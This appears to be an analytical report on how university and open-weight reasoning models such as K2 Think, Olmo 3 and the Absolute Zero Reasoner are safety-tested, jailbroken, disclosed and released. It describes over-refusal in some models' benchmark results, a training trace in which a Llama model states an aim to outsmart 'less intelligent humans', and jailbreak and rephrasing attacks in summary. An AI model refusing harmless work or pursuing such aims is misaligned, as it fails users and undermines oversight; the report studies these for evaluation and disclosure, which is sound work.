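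### K2 Think and its "Critical" grade

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the first K2 Think model on 100 requests from each of 23 public safety datasets. They scored it from 0 to 1 on each dataset, where 1 is safest. They called this red-teaming, and ten of the datasets do imitate attacks. But the requests came from existing datasets, so this was benchmark testing under the definition above.

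They grouped the datasets into four areas and averaged the scores within each. The model scored 0.83 for refusing harmful requests, 0.89 for staying safe through long conversations, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. The overall score, the average of these four, was 0.75.

Averages like these can hide large differences. The cybersecurity score combines 0.86 for not leaking personal information, 0.47 for not helping with cyberattacks and 0.35 for keeping its hidden instructions secret. With only 100 requests per dataset, each score is also imprecise. If p is the measured share of safe replies among n requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

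1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.47 and n = 100, the margin of error is about 0.10, so the true score for cyberattacks could plausibly be between 0.37 and 0.57.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged the weak areas and said they were working to improve the public deployment, which included a website. These improvements would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

MBZUAI says it ran a final safety evaluation of K2 Think V2 before releasing the model in January 2026. The institute used libra-eval, an open-source framework that runs a model through many public safety benchmarks. It also red-teamed the model on topics specific to certain regions and cultures, which standard benchmarks, mostly written in English, may cover poorly. The announcement does not give separate results for this work or describe how it was done. Based on the institute's description, K2 Think V2 is therefore at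 the third level.

The announcement and the model card from IFM, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, give the same summary:

| Area | Risk level | Safety rate | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Low | 98.20% | Violent, hateful or criminal requests, and medical ones |
| Truthfulness and reliability | Low | 97.98% | False information and attempts to deceive |
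| Societal alignment | Low | 97.25% | Prejudice, unequal treatment and toxic language |
| Data and infrastructure | Critical | 83.00% | Privacy, personal details and physical dangers |

Neither document defines "Critical". It might mean that a safety rate of 83% is unacceptably low, or that mistakes in this area are especially serious. The announcement links to a fuller report, but the summary doesn't give the cut-off between grades or a score at which the institute would have delayed the release. The institute found a weakness, labelled it "Critical", published the result and still released the weights. The model card adds only that the model's handling of sensitive personal information could improve.

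The model card still calls the four areas "Safety-4", but they have changed since the first version. Jailbreak resistance, where the first K2 Think scored 0.72, no longer has its own row, and cybersecurity isn't a main topic of any row. The rise from an overall 0.75 to rates mostly above 97% is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the model became.

MBZUAI separately reports that K2 Think V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. MBZUAI describes this as an improvement of over 66% on previous releases but doesn't give the earlier figure. The first model scored 47% on cyberattacks, and a rise from 47% to 89.5% would be an improvement of 90%, so the comparison probably uses a different test.

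According to the model card, IFM tested K2 Think V2's safety only at high reasoning effort, though users can also choose low or medium. The published safety rates may not hold at those settings, since turning Qwen3's thinking mode on or off changes how often it gives unsafe answers.

### Olmo 3's safety suite

Ai2 published far more detail about Olmo 3. During development it used six safety benchmarks that it had already used for older models, including those of *Tulu 3* (2024), its earlier project on training models after pre-training.

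| Benchmark | Requests | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful | Safe replies |
| Do Anything Now | 300 harmful, inside role-play jailbreaks | Refusing |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 harmful, using 13 jailbreak methods | Refusing |
| WildGuard | 749 written to get round safeguards | Safe replies |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful in disguise, 250 harmless that look similar | Refusing the harmful, answering the harmless |
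| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless that look similar | Refusing the harmful, answering the harmless |

Ai2 ran each benchmark three times and averaged the six scores, counting WildJailbreak's harmful and harmless halves equally. These are the results for the 32B Think model and four others, in percent:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Do Anything Now | WildJailbreak: harmful refused | WildJailbreak: harmless answered |
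|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think after fine-tuning | 64.8 | 66.5 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 99.2 |
| After preference training | 65.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 99.6 |
| After RLVR (released November 2025) | 68.8 | 73.5 | 20.2 | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, after more RLVR | 83.6 | 89.7 | 54.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Thinking | 82.7 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 47.0 | 94.0 |
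| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 63.6 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 13.7 | 99.2 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 88.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |

The model that Ai2 released in November 2025 was about as safe on average as Qwen3 32B, but it refused only a fifth of the role-play jailbreaks and a quarter of the disguised harmful requests. Its average safety score was also well below the 83.8 of Olmo 2 32B Instruct, Ai2's previous model, which doesn't write reasoning traces. Ai2 warned in the model card that users could easily prompt the new model into producing harmful content.

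Olmo 3.1 recovered from the earlier drop in safety scores. Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run on the same data, from 750 to 2,300 steps, and the average safety score rose by almost 15 points. It is unclear why safety improved so much, and Ai2's discussion of the main results covers the gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following but not this one. Some of the change was extra caution, as the updated model declined about 19 of the 250 harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with about one for the November model.

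K2-V2 Instruct has the highest average in the table, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The way Ai2 calculates the average explains how this is possible:

average = [ HarmBench + Do Anything Now + JailbreakTrigger + WildGuard + XSTest + ½(WildJailbreak harmful + WildJailbreak harmless) ] / 6

A model that refused every request would score 100 on the first four benchmarks, 44 on XSTest (200 correct out of 450) and 50 on WildJailbreak. Its average would be about 82, well above the 68.8 of the released Olmo 3 Think. Because the average mostly rewards refusing, readers need the separate scores to tell whether a model refuses only harmful requests or refuses everything.

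MBZUAI trained K2 Think V2 from K2-V2 Instruct and says the new version resolved the over-refusal of its previous model. That may be true, since further training can make a model more compliant, but neither the announcement nor the model card gives a refusal rate for harmless requests.

### Checks on Olmo's own scores

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think on material closely related to its safety tests. The fine-tuning data for the 32B model includes about 86,000 safety prompts, or 3.8% of the total, with replies that Ai2 generated using DeepSeek-R1. Most of these prompts come from the WildGuard and WildJailbreak projects, which also supply two of the six benchmarks in the test suite. A WildGuard classifier grades the model's replies on most of the suite. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped heavily with the test requests, but the remaining data still included the same kind of request.

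To guard against this problem, Ai2 also tested its models on four benchmarks it had not used in development. One of these, StrongReject, contains 2,294 harmful requests, most of which use one of 37 jailbreak techniques. The 32B model's score on it rose from 75.9 after fine-tuning to 80.8 in the November release and 90.5 in Olmo 3.1, so the improvement extends beyond the tests used in development. Nearly all the models score 100 on ToxiGen, a set of requests for insults about social groups, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

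Olmo 3.1 did worse than the November release on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.5%, and the bias score on ambiguous questions (zero is ideal) rose from 9.2 to 12.3. The headline average leaves out all four of these benchmarks, so it rose even though bias got worse.

In Ai2's tests, the 7B model's average safety score rose at every training stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. In an outside check using two other benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, Latif and colleagues found that preference training made the model's answers less safe. Reinforcement learning then reduced unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench. The final model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than the fine-tuned model on SORRY-Bench (7.6%, down from 8.9%) but slightly more on AILuminate (15.3%, up from 13.8%). Whether a training stage appears to make a model safer can therefore depend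 on the benchmark.

On the same Ai2 tests, with the same settings, the 7B Olmo 3 Think averaged 70.7, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model 54.0 and OpenThinker3-7B 31.6. OpenThinker3 refused 0.3% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Ai2 found that 73.3% of OpenThinker3's HarmBench replies were unsafe, whereas its developers had reported a harmfulness rate of 55.5%. The two teams used different graders and somewhat different sets of requests, so both figures can be right.

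### A safety score from a small laboratory

AIML-TUDA, the machine learning laboratory at TU Darmstadt, made Olmo 3.1 7B Think by continuing Ai2's reinforcement learning for about one more pass through the same data. The laboratory offers it as an upgrade to Ai2's 7B model and also built it as a control for an experiment on whether adding logic puzzles to the training helps a model. The control trained for just as long as the model it was compared with, but without the puzzles.

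The model card includes a safety result. The average rose from 70.7 to 74.5, while the score for open-ended chat fell by 10.5 points. Safety changed in the same direction as in Ai2's own 32B update, but by much less.

AIML-TUDA could report this figure easily because Ai2 publishes the program that runs its tests. The Darmstadt group adapted the program to its own computers and got safety, mathematics and coding scores from a single pipeline. The model card gives only the average, so a reader can't tell whether the extra 3.8 points come from resisting jailbreaks or from refusing more often in general. The card also doesn't mention red-teaming.

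Running such tests still takes computing time. While developing its 7B model, Ai2 used 10% to 20% of its computing budget on evaluation of all kinds, partly because reasoning models write long replies.

### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark presents each request in a fixed wording, so a model that does well on it may still give a harmful answer to someone who keeps rephrasing the request.

Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 different styles and measured how often models complied. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests, but with 91.5% of those written in the style that worked best against it. For the Qwen3 models with thinking on, compliance with the most effective style was between 97.9% and 99.1%. These are worst-case rates that ordinary users would not encounter, but a determined attacker needs only one style that works.

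A simple calculation shows how quickly repeated attempts add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

K2 Think V2 failed to refuse 10.5% of exploit requests. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 43% of the time in five attempts and 89% of the time in twenty. The true figures are probably lower, because a model may refuse some requests however a person words them. But someone with a downloaded copy can try as often as they like, and no company can suspend their account. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals altogether, a risk that the safety scores above don't measure.

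Reasoning adds ways to attack a model. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 30 tasks, including attacks that hijack the reasoning trace and prompts that make a model reason wastefully. They found that reasoning models tend to be more fragile than ordinary language models under such attacks, and existing evaluations do not fully capture these risks.

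### Dangerous knowledge and action

Most safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but don't test whether the answers it does give would work. K2 Think V2's 89.5% refusal rate would be the same whether or not the exploits it wrote were functional.

WMDP comes closest of the tests in the sample to measuring dangerous knowledge. It has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity relevant to weapons or attacks. Ai2 used 734 of them and reported the share that a model got wrong, so a higher score counts as safer. The 32B Think model got 40.2% wrong after fine-tuning and 32.7% wrong in its Olmo 3.1 version, so it became more knowledgeable about dangerous subjects while its average safety score rose from 64.8 to 83.6.

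On WMDP, a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format is marked wrong, which makes it appear safer. Ai2 reports a single WMDP score for all three subjects, so a gain in chemistry could hide a loss in cybersecurity. A high score on multiple-choice questions also does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

Testing a model as an agent, which takes many actions with software tools, requires a different kind of experiment. NIST, the American standards agency, tested the open model Kimi K3 on developing working exploits. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in 41 attempts, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. NIST also used a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

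None of the five groups reports a test like this. The omission matters little for K2 Think V2, because MBZUAI says it has not yet tuned that model to use tools. It would matter more for the institute's later K2-Horizon family, whose largest model the team trained specifically for search and tool use.

### Harmful traces and missing answers

Ai2 removes the reasoning trace before scoring a reply, so its safety results cover only the final answer. If a model wrote working instructions for a weapon in its trace and then refused in its final answer, the reply would count as safe. MBZUAI doesn't say in its announcement whether its safety rates for K2 Think V2 include traces.

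Latif and colleagues propose a stricter measure that counts a reply as unsafe if either part is:

h_any = max(h_trace, h_answer)

Each h is 1 if a judge finds substantial harmful help in that part of the reply and 0 if not. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 15 have a harmful answer, 20 have a harmful trace, and 10 have both. Judging only the answers gives an unsafe rate of 15%, while the stricter measure gives 25%.

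In these experiments, turning on Qwen3's thinking mode raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points when both reasoning traces and answers were counted, compared with 2 to 9 points when only answers were counted.

A reasoning model can also run out of tokens before it answers. VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. If Latif and colleagues had counted the missing answers as safe, the unsafe rate would have fallen to 11.7%, even though the model would have refused no more requests.

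## What do groups disclose when a model behaves worryingly?

Benchmarks measure behaviour that somebody expected. Guha and colleagues, for example, set out to measure OpenThinker's safety and published its poor scores in an appendix. Worrying behaviour can also turn up unplanned. In 2025, the people training the Absolute Zero Reasoner, from Tsinghua and its partners, noticed something odd in its reasoning traces. The same year, an outsider found a weakness in K2 Think, from the university institute MBZUAI, after its release.

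### A model that sets its own tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner writes its own programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Suppose it writes a program that returns the second-smallest number in a list, and chooses the input [5, 2, 9]. Python runs the program and gets 5. The model can then try to predict the output from the program and the input, or find any input that makes the program return 5, such as [1, 5]. It can also try to reconstruct the program from several inputs and outputs and a short description.

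The training software shows the model a few earlier tasks and prompts it to write a different one. It discards the new task if its program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. The model then tries to solve the remaining tasks, and training rewards it separately for writing tasks and for solving them.

Valid tasks join the pool of examples for later rounds. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

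Running programs written by a model is risky because a faulty or malicious program could delete files or reach other systems. Zhao and colleagues therefore block some packages that could harm the computer, such as Python's sys and shutil, and list them as forbidden in the model's instructions. This doesn't protect against harmful packages missing from the list. The project's code repository includes a warning that the component that runs the programs is for research only and isn't secure enough for production. A sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and nothing valuable to damage, would be safer.

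### The "uh-oh moment"

Most of the experiments used Qwen models, but Zhao and colleagues also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the method worked on another family. It raised the average score on code and mathematics only a little, from 16.0 to 19.2. At training step 132, however, the Llama model wrote a trace that surprised them. The trace began with a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be very hard to work out. Next, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

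Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", apparently a play on the "aha moment" that DeepSeek had reported from training R1. They list it among the main findings in their introduction, under the words "Safety alarms ringing", discuss it again in the results, and include the full trace in an appendix. In the conclusion, they list safety as a limitation because they had not addressed how to manage a system that improves itself. They think such a system still needs human oversight.

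The group doesn't say how often the model wrote alarming reasoning traces. The paper's introduction says it did so "occasionally" and the conclusion mentions "several instances", but the paper includes only one. Each training step used a batch of 384 responses, so by step 132 the model had written about 50,000, not counting extra attempts used to estimate how hard each task was. Three alarming traces would be a rate of 0.006% if someone had searched all 50,000 responses, but 1.5% if someone had read only 200.

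The printed trace also stops before the task, so readers can't see which program the model wrote, whether it passed the checks or whether it earned a reward. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the cause or report a follow-up experiment, but they encourage others to investigate. They said they were releasing their training logs along with the code and models. If the logs for the Llama run include full traces, an outsider could count the alarming ones.

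### A goal or an echo?

The trace may show that a model rewarded for setting hard problems had begun to treat outsmarting others, including people, as its purpose. Or the model may have been restating its instructions in a dramatic style picked up from its training data. The paper includes the instructions for setting each kind of task, and the trace closely matches those for tasks where the solver must predict an output.

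| The trace | The instructions |
|---|---|
| "extremely difficult to deduce the output from the input" | "demands deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input" |
| Keep machine learning models "such as Snippi" guessing | A "test subject" will have to work out the output of the code "snippet" |
| Outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans | The task is "meant to be an I.Q. test" |
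| "for the brains behind the future" | Nothing similar |

The instructions asked for a puzzle that would be hard to solve, so the aim of outsmarting the solver is close to what the model had been told to do. "Snippi" may be a garbled form of "snippet". The instructions don't mention machines or less intelligent humans, but language about superior minds is common in fiction and in writing about AI, and Llama's pre-training data would have included such language.

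Llama's other traces are also a poor guide to what it was doing. In one that Zhao and colleagues print, the model has to predict the output of a short program when the input is "cookie". In its reasoning, a variable contains "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program, and a test for the word "code" succeeds. It then gives the correct answer, False, which doesn't follow from this reasoning. When a model's stated reasoning matches its answers this poorly, one sentence about its aims is weak evidence of what it will do.

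The way training assigns rewards is a better reason for concern. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward r with the average μ and standard deviation σ for the same kind of task and the same role, setting or solving:

A = (r − μ) / σ

If A is positive, training makes the response more probable. Suppose tasks of this kind had earned 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the task that followed the alarming trace earned 0.75. Then A is 1.8, and training reinforces the whole response, including the sentence about outsmarting humans. The reward depends on how hard the task was, not on what the trace said. A phrase that served no purpose at first could therefore become more common because it tended to come before hard puzzles.

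Odd language could also spread through code comments. Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the programs the model wrote before training began, but not from later ones. If the model put a boast in one of these later comments, the software could show it that comment as part of an example in a later round, and the model could then repeat its own earlier text.

Some commentators on AI forums worried about a more serious version of this. The model is rewarded most for setting tasks that it usually fails, and it might fail some because they look unethical, for instance by seeming to involve hacking. It would then be rewarded for setting objectionable tasks and for learning to solve them anyway. Other researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, so the concern is plausible. There is little sign of the problem here, though.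 The tasks in the paper are short, self-contained functions on things like lists and text, which are unlikely to look unethical.

The trace looks more like an echo of the model's instructions than evidence of a goal, but a few simple tests would provide much better evidence. Someone could give the original Llama model the same instructions a thousand times and count similar statements. If they were about as common as in the trained model, the training didn't cause them. A second test would be to count them at each training step. If they became steadily more frequent, the rewards probably caused them. A third would be to look for them when the model solves tasks or chats with a user, where its instructions don't involve outsmarting anyone.

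### From preprint to conference

Zhao and colleagues later published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the model learned without any external data. In the conference version, they specified "external human or distillation data", which is more accurate because the base models had already learned from human text. Neither abstract mentions the alarming trace.

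Worrying behaviour reported by university groups can be hard to find in a search across many papers. An AI company can report an odd reasoning trace in its system card, the long safety report published with a major model, where readers expect to find it. A university group usually has only the paper, whose title and abstract describe the method. A safety researcher who searched abstracts for worrying behaviour would miss the Absolute Zero Reasoner paper, even though the group was more open about its model's odd trace than it had to be.

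### K2 Think's first week

On 9 September 2025, MBZUAI released K2 Think with the Abu Dhabi company G42. Within hours, Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI got past the model's refusals.

Adversa and the technology press made the news public. Çıtak covered it on 12 September, three days after the release. SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* quoted Polyakov at length. Both articles explained how the attack worked, so readers could try it. Neither included a response from MBZUAI or any information on whether Adversa had warned the institute first. Adversa may have warned it privately, but three days would have left very little time to develop and test a fix.

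The two articles give different impressions of how serious the problem was. In SecurityWeek's example, the model explained how to hotwire a car, which is illegal but easy to look up. Çıtak reported that the model also gave instructions for creating malware. Neither article says whether those instructions would have worked. Adversa, which sells AI security testing, had a commercial reason to publicize the result.

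MBZUAI had already disclosed that the model was easy to jailbreak. In the technical report published with it, Cheng and colleagues scored it 0.43 out of 1 for resisting role-play attacks and 0.37 for resisting harmful instructions hidden inside ordinary ones, and they described a weakness to indirect attacks. Polyakov's finding was new because it was a specific weakness that someone could try to fix, whereas developers can learn only that weaknesses exist from a low benchmark score.

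Finding where to fix it would have taken some work, because the public version of K2 Think was more than one model. A separate language model wrote a plan for each question. K2 Think then produced three answers, and another model chose the best. Someone who downloaded the weights and ran them alone would get a different system. Polyakov's description suggests that he used the website, but it isn't clear from the news reports whether the same attack worked on a downloaded copy. This matters for the remedy, because one of Çıtak's suggested fixes, limiting how many malicious requests one user can make, can work on a website but not on a copy running on the attacker's own computer.

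Cheng and colleagues presented the website as something the community could "stress-test" in the open. The first page of their report gives addresses for three team members. These are enough for questions about the research, but a security researcher can't tell from them who handles safety problems or how soon to expect an answer.

Four months later, MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2 and said the new model keeps following safety instructions through very long conversations. The announcement doesn't mention the 2025 incident. V2 has a different base model, so it may well respond differently to the same attack, but MBZUAI doesn't say whether it tested this.

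### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has long handled such findings through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, and the two agree on a publication date that gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix. After that date, the finder can publish whether or not the fix is ready, so the maintainer can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring it. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, an American organization that handles reports involving many companies, allows 45.

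The procedure needs some changes for an open-weight model. When a company fixes its website, every user gets the fix at once. A university group can publish corrected weights, but people who downloaded the old ones will keep using them unless they hear about the problem and switch. Copies that others have compressed, merged with another model or trained further may also still have the flaw. If half the users never update, keeping the flaw secret for 90 days while the group retrains the model protects only the other half. A short delay followed by a clear warning might do more good, since users who know about a flaw can add a filter or stop using the model.

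The group that receives a report may not be responsible for the flaw. Sky-T1, s1, LIMO and OpenThinker3 all started from Qwen2.5 models, so a flaw in one of them could come from Alibaba's original model, the teacher model's reasoning traces or the group's own training. If the original model has the same flaw, whoever found it should also tell Alibaba and the other groups that built on that model. For this kind of flaw, a central organization that passes on reports would be more useful than separate arrangements at every laboratory.

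A jailbreak is also harder to describe than an ordinary software bug, because a bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, while a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A useful report would therefore give the model version and settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. For K2 Think V2, it should include the reasoning effort level, because MBZUAI tested only the highest.

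AI researchers have begun to work out these differences. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK AI Security Institute in collaboration with the National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far cybersecurity methods can help with AI safeguards.

### The OLMo exercise

The best-known trial of public flaw reporting on an open research model took place in August 2024, before the university reasoning models existed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, in which 495 people at the DEF CON hacker convention looked for flaws in OLMo, the language model from the nonprofit Ai2.

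Participants had to show that Ai2 should tell the public more about what OLMo was for, what it could do or what hazards it posed. The organizers did not pay for harmful outputs alone, which are easy to get from almost any model. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports, decided on changes to the model's documentation and awarded cash prizes. This approach suits open-weight models because a group can correct a model card the same day, even if it can't recall or retrain the model.

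Judging reports also requires staff. If each of the 495 participants had sent one report and each report had taken half an hour to judge, the panel would have needed about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person. Ai2 has employees who can do this, but *Absolute Zero* has eleven authors who would have had to take the time from their next projects.

In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a more permanent system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and they want developers to run disclosure programmes that promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone whose model may be affected. The shared infrastructure would help university groups most, since they build on the same few models and can't each run a reporting office.

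Legal protection matters less for people testing open weights than for those testing a company's service, because testing a downloaded model doesn't require an account that the developer could suspend. But a licence or terms of use may still forbid requests that testers have to make. The model card for K2 Think V2, for example, bans using the model to create malicious content and lists no exception for safety research.

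### Who would receive a report?

The same model card lists no contact for safety problems. MBZUAI's terms of use make users "solely responsible" for how they use the model and for the consequences, and the authors and institutions accept no liability. Such terms are common in open software and don't stop MBZUAI from fixing flaws, but they include no instructions for a user who finds one.

Someone who finds a problem can also start a public discussion on the model's page on Hugging Face, where most groups publish their weights. That works for a mistake in the documentation, but it is a poor place to report a new jailbreak, because attackers could read the details before the developers do.

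Emails to the addresses on a paper are private, but the addresses go out of date. The first one on *Absolute Zero* belongs to a student account at Tsinghua. Students may lose access to such accounts or stop checking them after they graduate, while the weights stay online. The paper also lists addresses for senior authors, who are more likely to stay but may not know how to retrain the model. To fix a flaw two years later, a supervisor would need the training code, the data, a suitable computer and someone who remembered how the parts fit together.

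Even an institute with permanent staff moves on to newer models. MBZUAI released K2-Horizon less than eight months after K2 Think V2. People can keep using K2 Think V2 for years, but its model card doesn't say how long MBZUAI will keep responding to problems.

A small group could improve on this without hiring anyone. It could put a shared address on the model card, such as a laboratory address that forwards to current members, and ask people who find flaws to wait a fixed number of days before publishing them. If nobody plans to maintain the model, the card could say so. Users would then know to watch for new flaws themselves, and anyone who reported a flaw would know not to wait 90 days for a reply.

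## Do university groups stage or restrict their releases?

Ai2 and MBZUAI publish the weights, data and code for their reasoning models for anyone to download. A group can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it might want to hold some work back until it knows more about the risks. University researchers have been more cautious in a few other cases, such as with a chatbot demo at Stanford and the training data for a genome model.

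### Staged release, from GPT-2 onwards

Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, with a safety decision at each step. OpenAI made the idea well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and finally 1.5 billion.

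Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but little evidence that they had the skills or plans to carry it out. It also gave four outside institutions access to GPT-2. Cornell studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes so others could start building detectors before the largest model came out.

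OpenAI could not take back any GPT-2 weights it had released, but staging gave it some control over the larger models it still held. If problems had emerged with the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI could have delayed the next one. A laboratory that trains a single 7B model has no smaller version to release first, so it can only stage who gets the model or in what form.

How well staging works also depends on what other developers do. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 that he had trained himself, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI concluded that laboratories should tell each other more about their plans, since withholding a model achieves little if another laboratory releases an equivalent one soon after.

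At least one university group has staged a release. The University of Washington and Ai2 released GROVER, a model that could write convincing fake news, in steps and gave other researchers early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would have less reason to fear that a developer would cut them off for reporting unflattering results.

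### The gradient of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Its examples show how developers first released each system.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read the announcement, if there is one | Change or delete the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
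| Gradual or staged | Use whatever has come out so far | Withhold the next stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send requests through a website or app | Filter requests, close accounts | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tune | Filter, limit and track requests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights | Publish warnings and new versions | Meta's OPT-175B |
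| Fully open | Also study or repeat the training | Publish warnings and new versions | BLOOM |

A developer can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only ask them to stop using it.

A model can also become downloadable before its developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened. Companies including Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have since staged access to their models.

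### What Ai2 and MBZUAI put online

All ten main university-linked releases, from Sky-T1 to K2-Horizon, include the weights, and eight also include training data and code. Ai2's release, Olmo 3, is the best documented. Ai2 published the 7B and 32B versions together, without using the smaller model to decide whether to release the larger. For each Think model, anyone can download the pre-trained base, the versions after fine-tuning and preference training, the finished model, and checkpoints from individual training steps. The model card listed the training logs and a technical paper as still to come.

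The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry shows the same pattern for Olmo 3.1 32B Think and links separately to the data for each stage. The index's *K2* (2026) entry links to the weights, data and training code for MBZUAI's K2 Think V2. None of these pages mentions an application form or a waiting period.

Like Alibaba with Qwen, both institutions use the Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows people to sell the models. The index describes the licences on K2's datasets as "complicated", probably because the data comes from many sources with different terms.

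Ai2's guidelines on research and educational use and MBZUAI's ban on creating malicious content are separate from the Apache licence. Lambert points out that licences with such restrictions, like Llama's, are not open source, because the standard definition forbids discrimination against any field of use. A group that wants to call its model open source therefore has to state any guidelines or restrictions on use outside the licence, and it may be unclear to users whether these are binding.

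### Why researchers want every stage

Suppose a group reports that a thousand training examples greatly improved a model's reasoning. To check this, another laboratory needs the examples, the training code and the original model. It also needs the finished weights to tell whether a difference in results comes from the training or the test. If the group withheld any of these for six months, the claim would go unchecked for that long.

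Latif and colleagues could compare refusals across twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B because Ai2 had published them all, including those from earlier training stages. They found that preference training made the model's answers less safe, which they couldn't have learned from the finished model alone. Publishing every version therefore helps safety researchers directly, but it also puts less safe versions online.

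In those tests, the pre-trained model gave unsafe answers about five times as often as the finished Think model. Both are on the same website, so someone who wants fewer refusals can use the pre-trained model without knowing how to remove refusals from the finished one.

Withholding the intermediate versions of the 32B model would have achieved little. Its safety score rose by only four points between the fine-tuned version and the finished model, while its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 66.2% to 72.5%. A user who chose the earlier version would get a weaker model that was only slightly less safe. There is a stronger case for withholding the base model, but someone could still fine-tune the finished model to remove its refusals.

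For some projects, it is hard to say when the release happens. Lambert lists Marin alongside Olmo among the projects that publish weights, data and code. If a project like this trains in public and posts checkpoints during training, there is no finished, private model to test before release. By the time the last checkpoint appears, people may have been using a nearly identical one for weeks. The group therefore has to make its safety decisions earlier, either when it chooses its training data or at agreed points during training when it tests a checkpoint before posting it.

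### The Alpaca demo

On 13 March 2023, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, one of the first cheap university chatbots. The group used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained Meta's 7B LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). In a blind comparison with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

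The Alpaca group published the data and training recipe immediately and put the model on a public website, but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It allowed only non-commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms required restrictions and partly because it had not designed adequate safety measures. The website used OpenAI's moderation service to filter harmful content. The group also watermarked the model's answers with a statistical pattern that would help others recognize them.

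Eight days later, the group closed the demo. The researchers said it had mostly served its purpose, and cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The source code stayed public (The Stanford Daily, *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

After the demo closed, people could no longer get harmful or false answers from Alpaca just by opening a web page, but anyone with some technical skill and a copy of LLaMA could still train an equivalent. The history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) shows that the group uploaded a way to recover the original weights on 13 April, about three weeks later.

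The upload was a weight diff, a file containing the difference between the two models:

Δ = θ_Alpaca − θ_LLaMA

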